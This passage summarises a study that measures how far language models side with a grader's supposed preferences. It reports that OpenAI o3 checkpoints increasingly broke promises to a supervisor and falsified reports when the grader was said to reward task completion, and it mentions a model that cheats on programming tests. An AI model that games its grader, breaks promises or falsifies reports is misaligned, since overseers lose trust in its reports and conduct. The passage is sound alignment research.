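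The study defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences cause changes in its behaviour. To measure it, the researchers change the beliefs by further training. They write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what the grader and another party prefer, and train two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the developer prefers its absence. The other learns the reverse. The grader gap is

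rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the developer prefers f

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Changing only the grader's preference would not be enough, because the model might infer that users or developers want the same thing. The documents never show a model acting on the preferences, so the copies have no examples of such behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

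| Belief given to the model | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The late version also followed the grader's supposed preferred coding style more than the early version did, on average across 14 programming tests. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the trend isn't just a growing tendency to believe documents or obey authorities.

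Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the measure usually identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Redwood Research had trained another version in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap on one style feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

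This ability differs from the one that Song and Kwon and their colleagues studied. The model receives no rewards during the test, so it isn't learning by trial and error. It acts on a belief already trained into its weights, much as a goal-conditioned policy acts on its goal input. A model could be a strong reward-seeker in this sense and still make poor use of a list of scores in its prompt.

The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The method also works only if the documents change just the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't check this broadly on unrelated tasks. They add that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to revise the documents and the training many times to get reliable results.
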